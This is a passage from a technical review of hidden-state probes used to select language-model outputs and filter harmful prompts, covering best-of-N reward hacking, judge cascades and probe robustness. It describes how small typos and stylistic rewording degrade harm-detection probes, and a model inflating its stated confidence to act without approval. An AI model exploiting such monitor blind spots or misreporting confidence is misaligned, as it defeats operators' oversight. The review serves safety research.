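Two other experiments found small gains from using hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.814 with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.778 for a classifier using features of the text. The gain was almost the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 points more accurately than features of the prompt, a difference within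 the noise. They were 7.4 points better than a word-count classifier at telling refusals from made-up answers. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must contain that information. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent at all.

### Why other experiments favour hidden states

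These results seem to conflict with two other findings. Li and Zhu found that hidden states gave a within-question AUROC of 0.714 on school maths, compared with 0.519 for text. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked factual answers much better than any score based on token probabilities. Differences in the baseline, the task and the training explain much of the apparent conflict.

Li and Zhu's text-only network was a weak baseline because it was still learning to process language. The fine-tuned language model in the looped-model experiment already had that ability, and it performed as well as the probe.

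How much a text reader or a simple score can find depends on the task. Anyone can see that a conclusion is unfinished, but hidden states can add more when the output is a short factual answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.636 on trivia for the probability of the answer's tokens. A classifier using reasoning length, stated confidence, hesitations and token probability reached 0.858, and the probe reached 0.948. But the probe's lead over answer frequency disappeared when the comparison was limited to answers to the same question. Comparing the probe with token probabilities alone would have made it look like a far better selector than it was.

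A probe can also be trained to detect differences between candidates, as with Li and Zhu's pairwise loss. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes another way to do this, for language models that refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. For each problem, the method averages the activations of all attempts and subtracts this average from each attempt's activations. This removes whatever the attempts have in common, including the problem's difficulty. The probe is then the direction from the average failed attempt to the average successful one.

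Pairwise training seems to help only modestly. In Li and Zhu's experiments, replacing a pointwise loss with a pairwise one raised within-question AUROC by about 0.03 on both benchmarks. The trivia probe for Qwen3-14B, trained with a pointwise loss on roughly one answer per question, reached 0.743 on its own dataset, slightly above Li and Zhu's figure for school maths. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a pairwise loss is neither necessary for a useful ranking nor enough for a strong one.

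## How the selection rule and the number of samples change the errors

With an imperfect score, a threshold filter lets through roughly the same share of bad outputs however many candidates the system draws. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so drawing more candidates can make bad outputs much rarer or much more common.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs are harmful, and a probe flags harmful outputs with a known true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The filter passes the harmful outputs that the probe misses and the harmless ones that it doesn't flag. The harmful share of what passes is therefore:

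$$\frac{p(1-\text{TPR})}{p(1-\text{TPR})+(1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

If $p$ = 5%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%, then 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. The filter passes 50 harmful outputs and 9,025 harmless ones, so about 0.55% of the outputs it passes are harmful. It also discards 475 harmless outputs.

If the system draws N candidates and returns a random one of those that pass, the harmful share is 0.55% whether N is 1 or 64, because the formula does not include N. Extra candidates only make it more likely that at least one passes. In the example, the filter blocks a single output 9.25% of the time and both of two outputs 0.86% of the time.

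This result assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful output, which is rarely true. At the opposite extreme, 5 prompts out of 100 always produce harmful outputs and the other 95 never do. With one candidate per prompt, the harmful share of returned outputs is still 0.55%. With 16 candidates, the probe passes at least one harmful output for 81% of the dangerous prompts if its errors are independent. The harmful share then rises to 4.1%, close to the 5% expected with no filter. An operator can prevent this rise by refusing the prompt after the first few flagged candidates instead of sampling until one passes. A prompt-side probe also helps because it can detect the dangerous prompts directly.

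### The errors that best-of-N multiplies

Now suppose that 5% of the candidates for every prompt are harmful, and that the probe scores four fifths of these below every harmless candidate but the remaining fifth, 1% of all candidates, above every harmless one. Best-of-N returns a high-scoring harmful candidate whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. It returns a low-scoring harmful candidate only if the whole pool consists of them.

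The last column of the table shows a filter that uses the same probe, blocks 5% of harmless candidates and picks at random among those that pass.

| N | Best-of-N returns a blind-spot candidate | Best-of-N returns any harmful candidate | Filter returns any harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 64 | 47% | 47% | 1.1% |

Increasing N from 1 to 2 cuts the rate of harmful outputs by more than half, because best-of-N almost eliminates the errors that the probe recognises. At larger N, most of the remaining errors are ones the probe misses. At N = 64, the user gets a harmful output nearly half the time, although only 5% of the model's samples are harmful.

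The probe in this example has a within-question AUROC of 0.80, higher than most of the probes in the previous section. AUROC gives every pair of candidates equal weight, but best-of-N with a large N depends on the few candidates the probe scores highest. Two probes with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at N = 64.

### How far selection can move the outputs

The selector can return an output only if the model has sampled it, so best-of-N can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of N. Researchers usually measure the overall change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-N to its probability under ordinary sampling, averaged over the outputs that the selector returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

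The value follows from the ranking alone. Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For that output to win, the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by about $N u^{N-1}$. With N = 16, this factor is 16 at the top of the ranking and 0.0005 in the middle. Averaging the logarithm of the factor gives:

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

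The formula gives about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 10 for 60,000, and each doubling of N adds less than 0.7. Many papers treated it as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, selection can at most return the better one every time. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the model hardly ever writes the same output twice, but it can be far too high for short factual answers.

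Beirami and colleagues also showed that, with N candidates, the returned output beats an ordinary sample on the selector's own score at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for 16 candidates and 98.5% for 64. Going from 16 to 64 therefore raises the limit by only about four percentage points, while it triples the harm in the blind-spot example.

### When more candidates make the result worse

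*Over-optimisation* is the point at which selecting harder for an imperfect score lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. People also call it reward hacking, or an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can happen with independent random sampling, as in the table above, and doesn't require any intent in the model.

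Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, used one of these to select outputs, and graded the selected outputs with the large one. The large model's grade first rose and then fell as N grew. With $d$ for the square root of the KL formula, the curve was:

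$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$\alpha$ measures how useful the score is at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly selection starts to exploit the score's errors. The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d = 2$, or roughly 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held up well when they tested them with up to 60,000.

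Random noise in the score is not enough to explain the fall in quality. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the selected output keeps getting better as N grows, though more slowly than its score. Quality falls only if errors become more common towards the top of the score range.

One way this can happen is that wrong answers have more widely spread scores than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. With few candidates, the means matter most, and right answers usually have the higher mean. With many candidates, the spread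 takes over. If right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have a lower mean $\mu_w$ and a wider spread $\sigma_w$, the best wrong candidate catches up at about:

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose right answers score 1 higher than wrong answers on average, and their scores have a spread of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a spread of 1.5, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about 7 candidates. With a spread of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000. The turning point is therefore very sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores, which papers on probes rarely report. If within-question AUROC, the chance that a right candidate outscores a wrong one, is above one half, choosing from two candidates is better than taking one, but this doesn't establish whether choosing from 64 is better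 or worse.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the 10,000 solutions per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*, scored with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average score and wrong answers the wider spread, so accuracy should eventually fall. Over all problems, though, accuracy was still rising at the largest N. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. On the subset of problems where over-optimisation occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Yano and colleagues chose this subset because it showed over-optimisation, so the size of the fall is not typical. Still, the selector can get worse on some problems even when average accuracy rises.

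The same pattern appears in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, using an imperfect score to choose among possible actions. Across 60 cases, the share of tasks that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. In one group of tasks about human safety, that share fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The paper highlights several groups, including this one, because the effect was strong in them.

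All of these scores come from external judges or other learned scorers, not from probes on the generator. But the same arithmetic applies to any score. In the tests described earlier, results from stable rank, SWIFT and most confidence measures sometimes levelled off or declined as N grew, though most declines were small. Most tests of probes stop at 64 candidates or fewer, so they would miss a turning point at several hundred.

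More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and tried values of N up to 8,192 for each. The best quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but much faster growth fits badly. Probes often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand questions. If they follow a similar rule, more labels will postpone over-optimisation without removing it.

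### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates, and an operator with labelled questions can find the best number, N, by trial. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that average quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the search easy. This is safe to assume if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. If quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, average quality can do the same as N grows.

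Khalaf and colleagues also tested *soft best-of-N*, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. A candidate's chance of being picked equals the weight of its vote in Taubenfeld and colleagues' method, with a setting $\lambda$ in place of $1/T$. A larger $\lambda$ favours high scores more strongly. In one experiment, they deliberately made the score misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ had about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N. Choosing $\lambda$ requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs. In another experiment, some scores were so poor that it was best to ignore them by setting $\lambda = 0$.

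Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. While the model is sampling, the software fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to right answers, and stops when it estimates that wrong answers have caught up with right ones in score. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, this used 28% fewer samples, with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the problems with over-optimisation, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%. That is well below the 15.7% that best-of-N reached with 32 candidates, so the rule often stops too late.

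Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual candidates. A learned score is most reliable on text like its training data, and a larger pool contains more unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's hidden state for typical responses. The prediction tends to be worse on an unusual response, and the selector subtracts the prediction error from the response's score. They train the network only on GSM8K and test it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

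| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But the selector in the last row, which ignores the reward, did nearly as well there and better on the other two benchmarks, where the reward model made selection worse. The accuracies on MATH-500 are also very low for this model. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a single sample from Llama-3.2-3B was right on 39.0% of MATH problems, so the prompts or the grading may have lowered the accuracies here. The GSM8K result is therefore more informative. The penalty uses the reward model's hidden states, but an operator could build the same kind of penalty from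 those of the model that wrote the candidates.

If the operator knows which flaw the score favours, they can use a probe to counter it. An early example is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which addressed *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, adding either that the user liked the poem or that the user disliked it. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. When a reward model chose among N candidates, for N up to 32, sycophancy increased with N. They then trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy and subtracted its scaled output from the reward. With this new score, sycophancy decreased as N grew.

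Their probe also read the reward model's activations, so the result shows that a probe can correct an external reward model, not that the generator's own hidden states reveal sycophancy. The experiment measured only sycophancy, and the penalty could lower the quality of the feedback in other ways. The penalty also corrects only the flaw that someone has identified and labelled, so best-of-N will still select outputs that exploit the reward model's other flaws.

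### Choosing repairs to false claims

The best evidence that a probe on the generator can keep improving selection at large N comes from a task where answers have no fixed form. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked on *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their system works in four steps.

1. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false.
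2. If the estimate exceeds a cut-off, the system shows the claim to the model again and asks it to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. The model writes N such responses. A majority vote decides between retracting and correcting.
4. Among the responses that take the winning action, the system returns the one that a third probe scores highest. There is one such probe for retractions and another for corrections.

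Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, supplied the training labels and also judged the final results.

The researchers took 256 responses per false claim from the original Gemma model and scored them with both the probes and Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10. The share of successful repairs rose all the way to N = 256 with the probes but only slightly with Gemma's grades, and at N = 256 the probes were ahead by nearly 15 percentage points. So the scores showed no sign of over-optimisation over this range.

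The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma received only a prompt and its ten-point scale produces many ties. Training a judge of similar size on the same labels might have narrowed the gap, as fine-tuning did for the judge in the tests of SWIFT. Because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, the probes may also have learned some of its mistakes. To limit this risk, the researchers checked samples of Gemini's verdicts by hand.

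The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is a different measurement. It comes from the whole system, with 32 responses per claim and Gemma trained using the probes' scores as rewards. Of the 58 points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 come from inserting repairs into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. Only 13 come from the repairs themselves. Without best-of-N, the total was only slightly lower, so choosing well among repairs contributes little to the headline figure.

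The system also can't repair a claim that it doesn't flag. On validation data, the probe that detects false claims had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, with a cut-off of 0.7 that the researchers had not tuned for the test, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of the false claims. Of the false claims flagged, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. These figures imply that the model corrected or properly retracted about a third of all false claims. A lower cut-off would flag more false claims but also more true ones.

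### Declining to answer

If every candidate is probably wrong, the best choice is to return none of them. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how a system's error rate changes as it declines more questions. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. (Some researchers also use "coverage" to mean oracle accuracy.) To draw the curve, an operator sorts the answers from highest to lowest score, lowers the cut-off step by step, and plots risk against coverage at each step.

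Suppose a system answers ten questions, and when the answers are ranked from highest score to lowest, the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Returning only the top five gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 0%. Returning the top eight gives 80% coverage and 12.5% risk, and returning all ten gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the risk near 30% at every level of coverage.

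Recognising hard questions helps a system decide when to decline, though it doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. A prompt-side probe with this ability can lower the risk considerably. So can a response-side probe that detects errors well but selects poorly, such as the trivia probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. An operator could choose the answer by majority vote and use the probe to decide whether to return it.

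The operator sets the cut-off by picking an acceptable risk and finding the lowest cut-off that achieves it on held-out questions with known answers. This test has to include the whole selector, with the same N as in use. Suppose 5% of wrong candidates score above 0.9, and the operator uses 0.9 as the cut-off. If a question has 16 wrong candidates and no right one, the chance that at least one scores above 0.9 is 56%. With 64 wrong candidates, it is 96%. A cut-off that works well for single answers can become almost useless after best-of-N, because it is applied to the highest of many scores.

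The held-out set also has to be large enough. Even if 300 answers above the cut-off include no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Trying many cut-offs on the same questions and keeping the best one makes the risk look lower than it is, for the same reason that the top score in best-of-N overstates the quality of the chosen answer.

A further problem arises when the score is a confidence that the model states in words. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a model that gains from accurate confidence reports and also gains when a high report allows it to act without approval. Suppose the true chance of success is $p$ and the model reports $r$. It loses $w_C(r-p)^2$ for inaccuracy, and it gains $w_A r$ because a higher report makes approval more likely. The best report is then:

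$$r = p + \frac{w_A}{2w_C}$$

With $w_C = 1$ and $w_A = 0.2$, a model with a 60% chance of success does best by reporting 70%. Under a strict cut-off, a model whose chance of success is far below the cut-off reports it honestly, because the penalty for exaggerating that much would be too large, while a model slightly below the cut-off reports the cut-off itself. Lovén and colleagues report that best-of-N experiments on three families of open models confirmed their predictions. A probe on hidden states doesn't use the stated number, but the same incentive appears if training rewards the model for outputs that pass the probe.

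### Passing uncertain cases to a judge

A system can also send doubtful outputs to a slower, more accurate judge instead of refusing them. In such a *cascade*, the probe checks every output and the judge checks only those the probe is unsure about. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied cascades for detecting high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which a bad response could do serious harm. In their cascades, a language model examines the conversations that a probe selects. AI companies have since built similar cascades to screen for misuse. Prasad and colleagues suggest a cascade for rewards, with a check that uses more resources wherever a probe's confidence is low.

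The earlier filter, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, can serve as a first stage that passes flagged outputs to a judge instead of discarding them. Suppose the judge confirms 95% of the harmful outputs it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The table also includes a more sensitive first stage, with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 20%. The figures are invented, and 5% of outputs are harmful, as before.

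| System | Outputs the judge reads | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | none | 90% | 5% | 0.55% |
| Probe, then judge | 9% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 0.76% |
| Sensitive probe, then judge | 24% | 93.1% | 2% | 0.37% |

Adding a judge behind the same cut-off reduces false alarms tenfold but lets slightly more harm through, because the judge wrongly clears some of the harmful outputs that the probe caught. The judge checks only the outputs that the probe flags, so to catch more harm, the operator has to lower the probe's cut-off and run the judge on more outputs. In this example, the sensitive cascade makes fewer errors of both kinds than the probe alone and uses the judge on only a quarter of the outputs.

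A harmful output that the probe rates as clearly safe still never reaches the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of the outputs rated clearly safe would at least show roughly how many of them are harmful. If 1 in 100 is harmful, a sample of 300 will contain at least one harmful output about 95% of the time.

In selection, the judge can examine the probe's highest-scoring candidates instead of the doubtful cases. It might, for instance, choose among the top four of 64. In the earlier example, best-of-64 returned a blind-spot candidate 47% of the time. If the judge also had a 10% chance of misjudging each blind-spot candidate, independently of the others, the figure would fall to about 6%. The benefit depends on the judge making different mistakes from the probe. If it misjudged the same candidates, the figure would stay at 47%.

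## What happens when inputs or the model change

The error rates in the previous section hold only if a probe's scores behave in use as they did when the operator measured them. But users raise new subjects and make typing errors, and operators update their models. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to develop a selector and the data it is used on. Some shifts move all the scores by a similar amount, while others change which outputs score higher.

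### A shifted score and a broken ranking

Suppose a probe scores four candidates for one question, and a filter keeps every candidate that scores at least 1. The table gives the original scores and three ways they might change.

| Candidate | Correct | Original score | All fall by 2 | All rise by 2 | Ranking breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| B | yes | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
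| C | no | 0.3 | −1.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| D | no | −0.8 | −2.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

With the original scores, the filter passes the two right answers. When the scores fall, it passes nothing, and when they rise, it passes everything. A new cut-off would fix this. Best-of-N returns A in all three cases because the order of the scores stays the same. If the order changes so that C, a wrong answer, scores highest, best-of-N returns C, and no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

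Declining to answer and passing doubtful cases to a judge also depend on a cut-off, so a shift in scores harms them as it harms the filter. Best-of-N is safe only if the shift affects all the candidates' scores alike, because a shift that depends on a candidate's length or format can change the ranking.

Either failure can occur because the hidden states have moved, but movement alone doesn't prove that a probe has failed. A linear probe's score changes only when the hidden state moves along the direction of the probe's weights. If the weights are (1, 0), a hidden state that moves from (2, 1) to (2, 5) keeps its score of 2.

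### Ordinary typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far ordinary typing errors move hidden states. In 100 prompts, they replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard and compared three models' hidden states before and after. The hidden state at the mistyped token rotated by 43° to 56° on average, but its length hardly changed. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

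A typo matters most when it is close to the token that the probe reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final hidden state by 4.7°. Typing a slash instead of the final question mark rotated it by 26.4°. For comparison, the final hidden states of different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

The researchers then trained probes on the same model to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a linear probe on the last token caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. After about three small edits per prompt, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. The AUROC barely reflected this drop, falling from 0.998 to 0.993. No cut-off could restore the 97.4% detection rate while still flagging only 1% of harmless prompts, because some malicious prompts now scored below the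 highest-scoring harmless ones.

The next table shows how many percentage points of true positive rate each type of probe lost, measured at a 1% false positive rate. The last column gives the losses in a stress test with a typo in every second word.

| What the probe reads | Edits near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
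| All tokens, plain average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Pooling over many tokens almost removes the effect of a few edits in one place. When typos affect half the words, a plain average includes all the affected tokens, while the last two methods can give them less influence. A larger network that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, so the choice of tokens matters more here than the complexity of the probe.

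An operator who wants to keep a one-token probe can add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the hidden state at its end, and remove the text before the model answers. A probe trained on that hidden state lost 0.6 points. The original probe lost 3.7 points even after training on prompts with typos.

These are all prompt-side probes, so the typos affect a filter but not the choice among candidates. A response-side probe that reads only the last token might have a related weakness, scoring two equally good candidates differently if they end with different punctuation. David and colleagues didn't test this, but their results support pooling over tokens, as SWIFT does.

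### Rounding and batch size

The same model can also produce slightly different hidden states for the same text, because rounding depends on how many requests a server processes together in a batch and whether it uses 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested three models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages, and had the models continue each text by greedy decoding. The table shows how often a probe classified the same example differently in two set-ups.

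| Token the probe reads | All examples | Both runs wrote the same tokens | The runs wrote different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changes the verdict on a given text. But it sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model writes, and the rest of the text then differs. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the batch size made a quarter of the outputs differ within the first 20 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, no output differed, and none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

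The ranking hardly changed in any of these tests, with AUROC moving by at most 0.0005. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a selector that scores each candidate as the model writes it, since a changed text is another sample. Rounding matters more to an operator who needs to reproduce an earlier decision. Candidates for the same question can have nearly equal scores, so best-of-N choices may change more often than verdicts on these fairly easy classification tasks.

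### New subjects and new kinds of question

Truth probes can fail when statements are negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a model with 33 billion parameters. The probes were right on 81% to 83% of statements about science, depending on the layer, but on only 37% to 41% of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Azaria and Mitchell's probes had done well on topics left out of training, which suggested that they detected a general signal of truth, and the results on negated statements gave an early reason to doubt that.

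A misplaced cut-off can't explain this result. About half the negated statements were true, so a probe that ranked true statements above false ones would be right at least half the time, even if its cut-off made it label every statement false. These probes labelled false statements as true more often than they did true statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53–60%.

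In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to judge whether a model's own answers are correct. They trained one probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the others. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but probes for biology and maths did not transfer well to other subjects. Training on six datasets together did not produce a good probe for the seventh. A probe trained on all seven performed nearly as well as those trained on single datasets, so one probe can serve several tasks if its training data covers them.

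Transfer was better in other tests, such as those that applied HSRM to olympiad problems and the trivia probe from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* to maths. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked answers to MMLU exam questions better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Probes may transfer poorly because hidden states contain both general and specialised signals of truth, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of the two. In a model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes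 trained on all the domains together worked well on every one, including sycophancy. Poor transfer therefore shows only that the training examples did not isolate the general signal, not that the hidden states lack one.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors using activations did much worse when the lying came from training rather than from a prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even within one subject, transfer depends on the difficulty of the questions, the layer, and the instructions in the prompt. Of all these tests, only HSRM's had a probe choose among several answers to the same question, so the others may overstate how well a selector would transfer.

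### Probes that learn the style of harmful requests

A probe can seem almost perfect because the harmful prompts in its training data differ from the harmless ones in style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on everyday instructions and one collection of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

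These low figures don't show whether harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, because each new test set contained only one kind of prompt and the cut-off stayed fixed. A result of 0% means that every harmful prompt scored below the cut-off, but they may still have scored above the harmless prompts. In that case, a new cut-off would fix the filter.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the probes had learned style. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests but keep the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words,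 such as one about killing a Python process (a running computer program). The models themselves were much more accurate when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, scoring at least 96.5% on four datasets.

Results look better on measures that don't use a cut-off. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) left each of 13 datasets out of training in turn and compared its malicious prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was about 0.80 on two of the harder datasets, and with Qwen3.5-9B it was typically near 0.95. Adding an instruction to classify the message raised the average AUROC by three to four points for Llama and a Gemma model. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement doesn't show that the probe detects harm itself.

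Probes detect more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on prompts from other sources. The probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

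### When the operator changes the model

Changing the sampling temperature doesn't change the hidden states the model computes for a given text, so a probe gives that text the same score. But texts sampled at a higher temperature often contain more errors and may be unlike the probe's training data. Scores based on token probabilities can change even for identical text if the software records the probabilities after applying the temperature. In the earlier example with three tokens, the log-probability of the most likely token was −0.41 at temperature 1 and −0.14 at 0.5. A cut-off chosen at one temperature would then be wrong at the other.

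*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and *fine-tuning* trains the model further on new data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared their effects on probes trained before the update. The tests covered two models, four kinds of probe and twelve updates. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases after quantisation. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantised.

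The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had such a drop, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones. In a smaller comparison of only 12 cases, response-side probes lost 0.082 of AUROC and prompt-side probes lost 0.030. The larger loss matters for selectors because they need response-side probes. Retraining usually recovered almost all the loss, so the information was still in the hidden states and only its direction had changed.

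After a model update, a probe's cut-off may need to be reset even if its ranking is still accurate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a public successor. The false positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 tests. The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, which raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% but lowered the AUROC only from 0.917 to 0.911.

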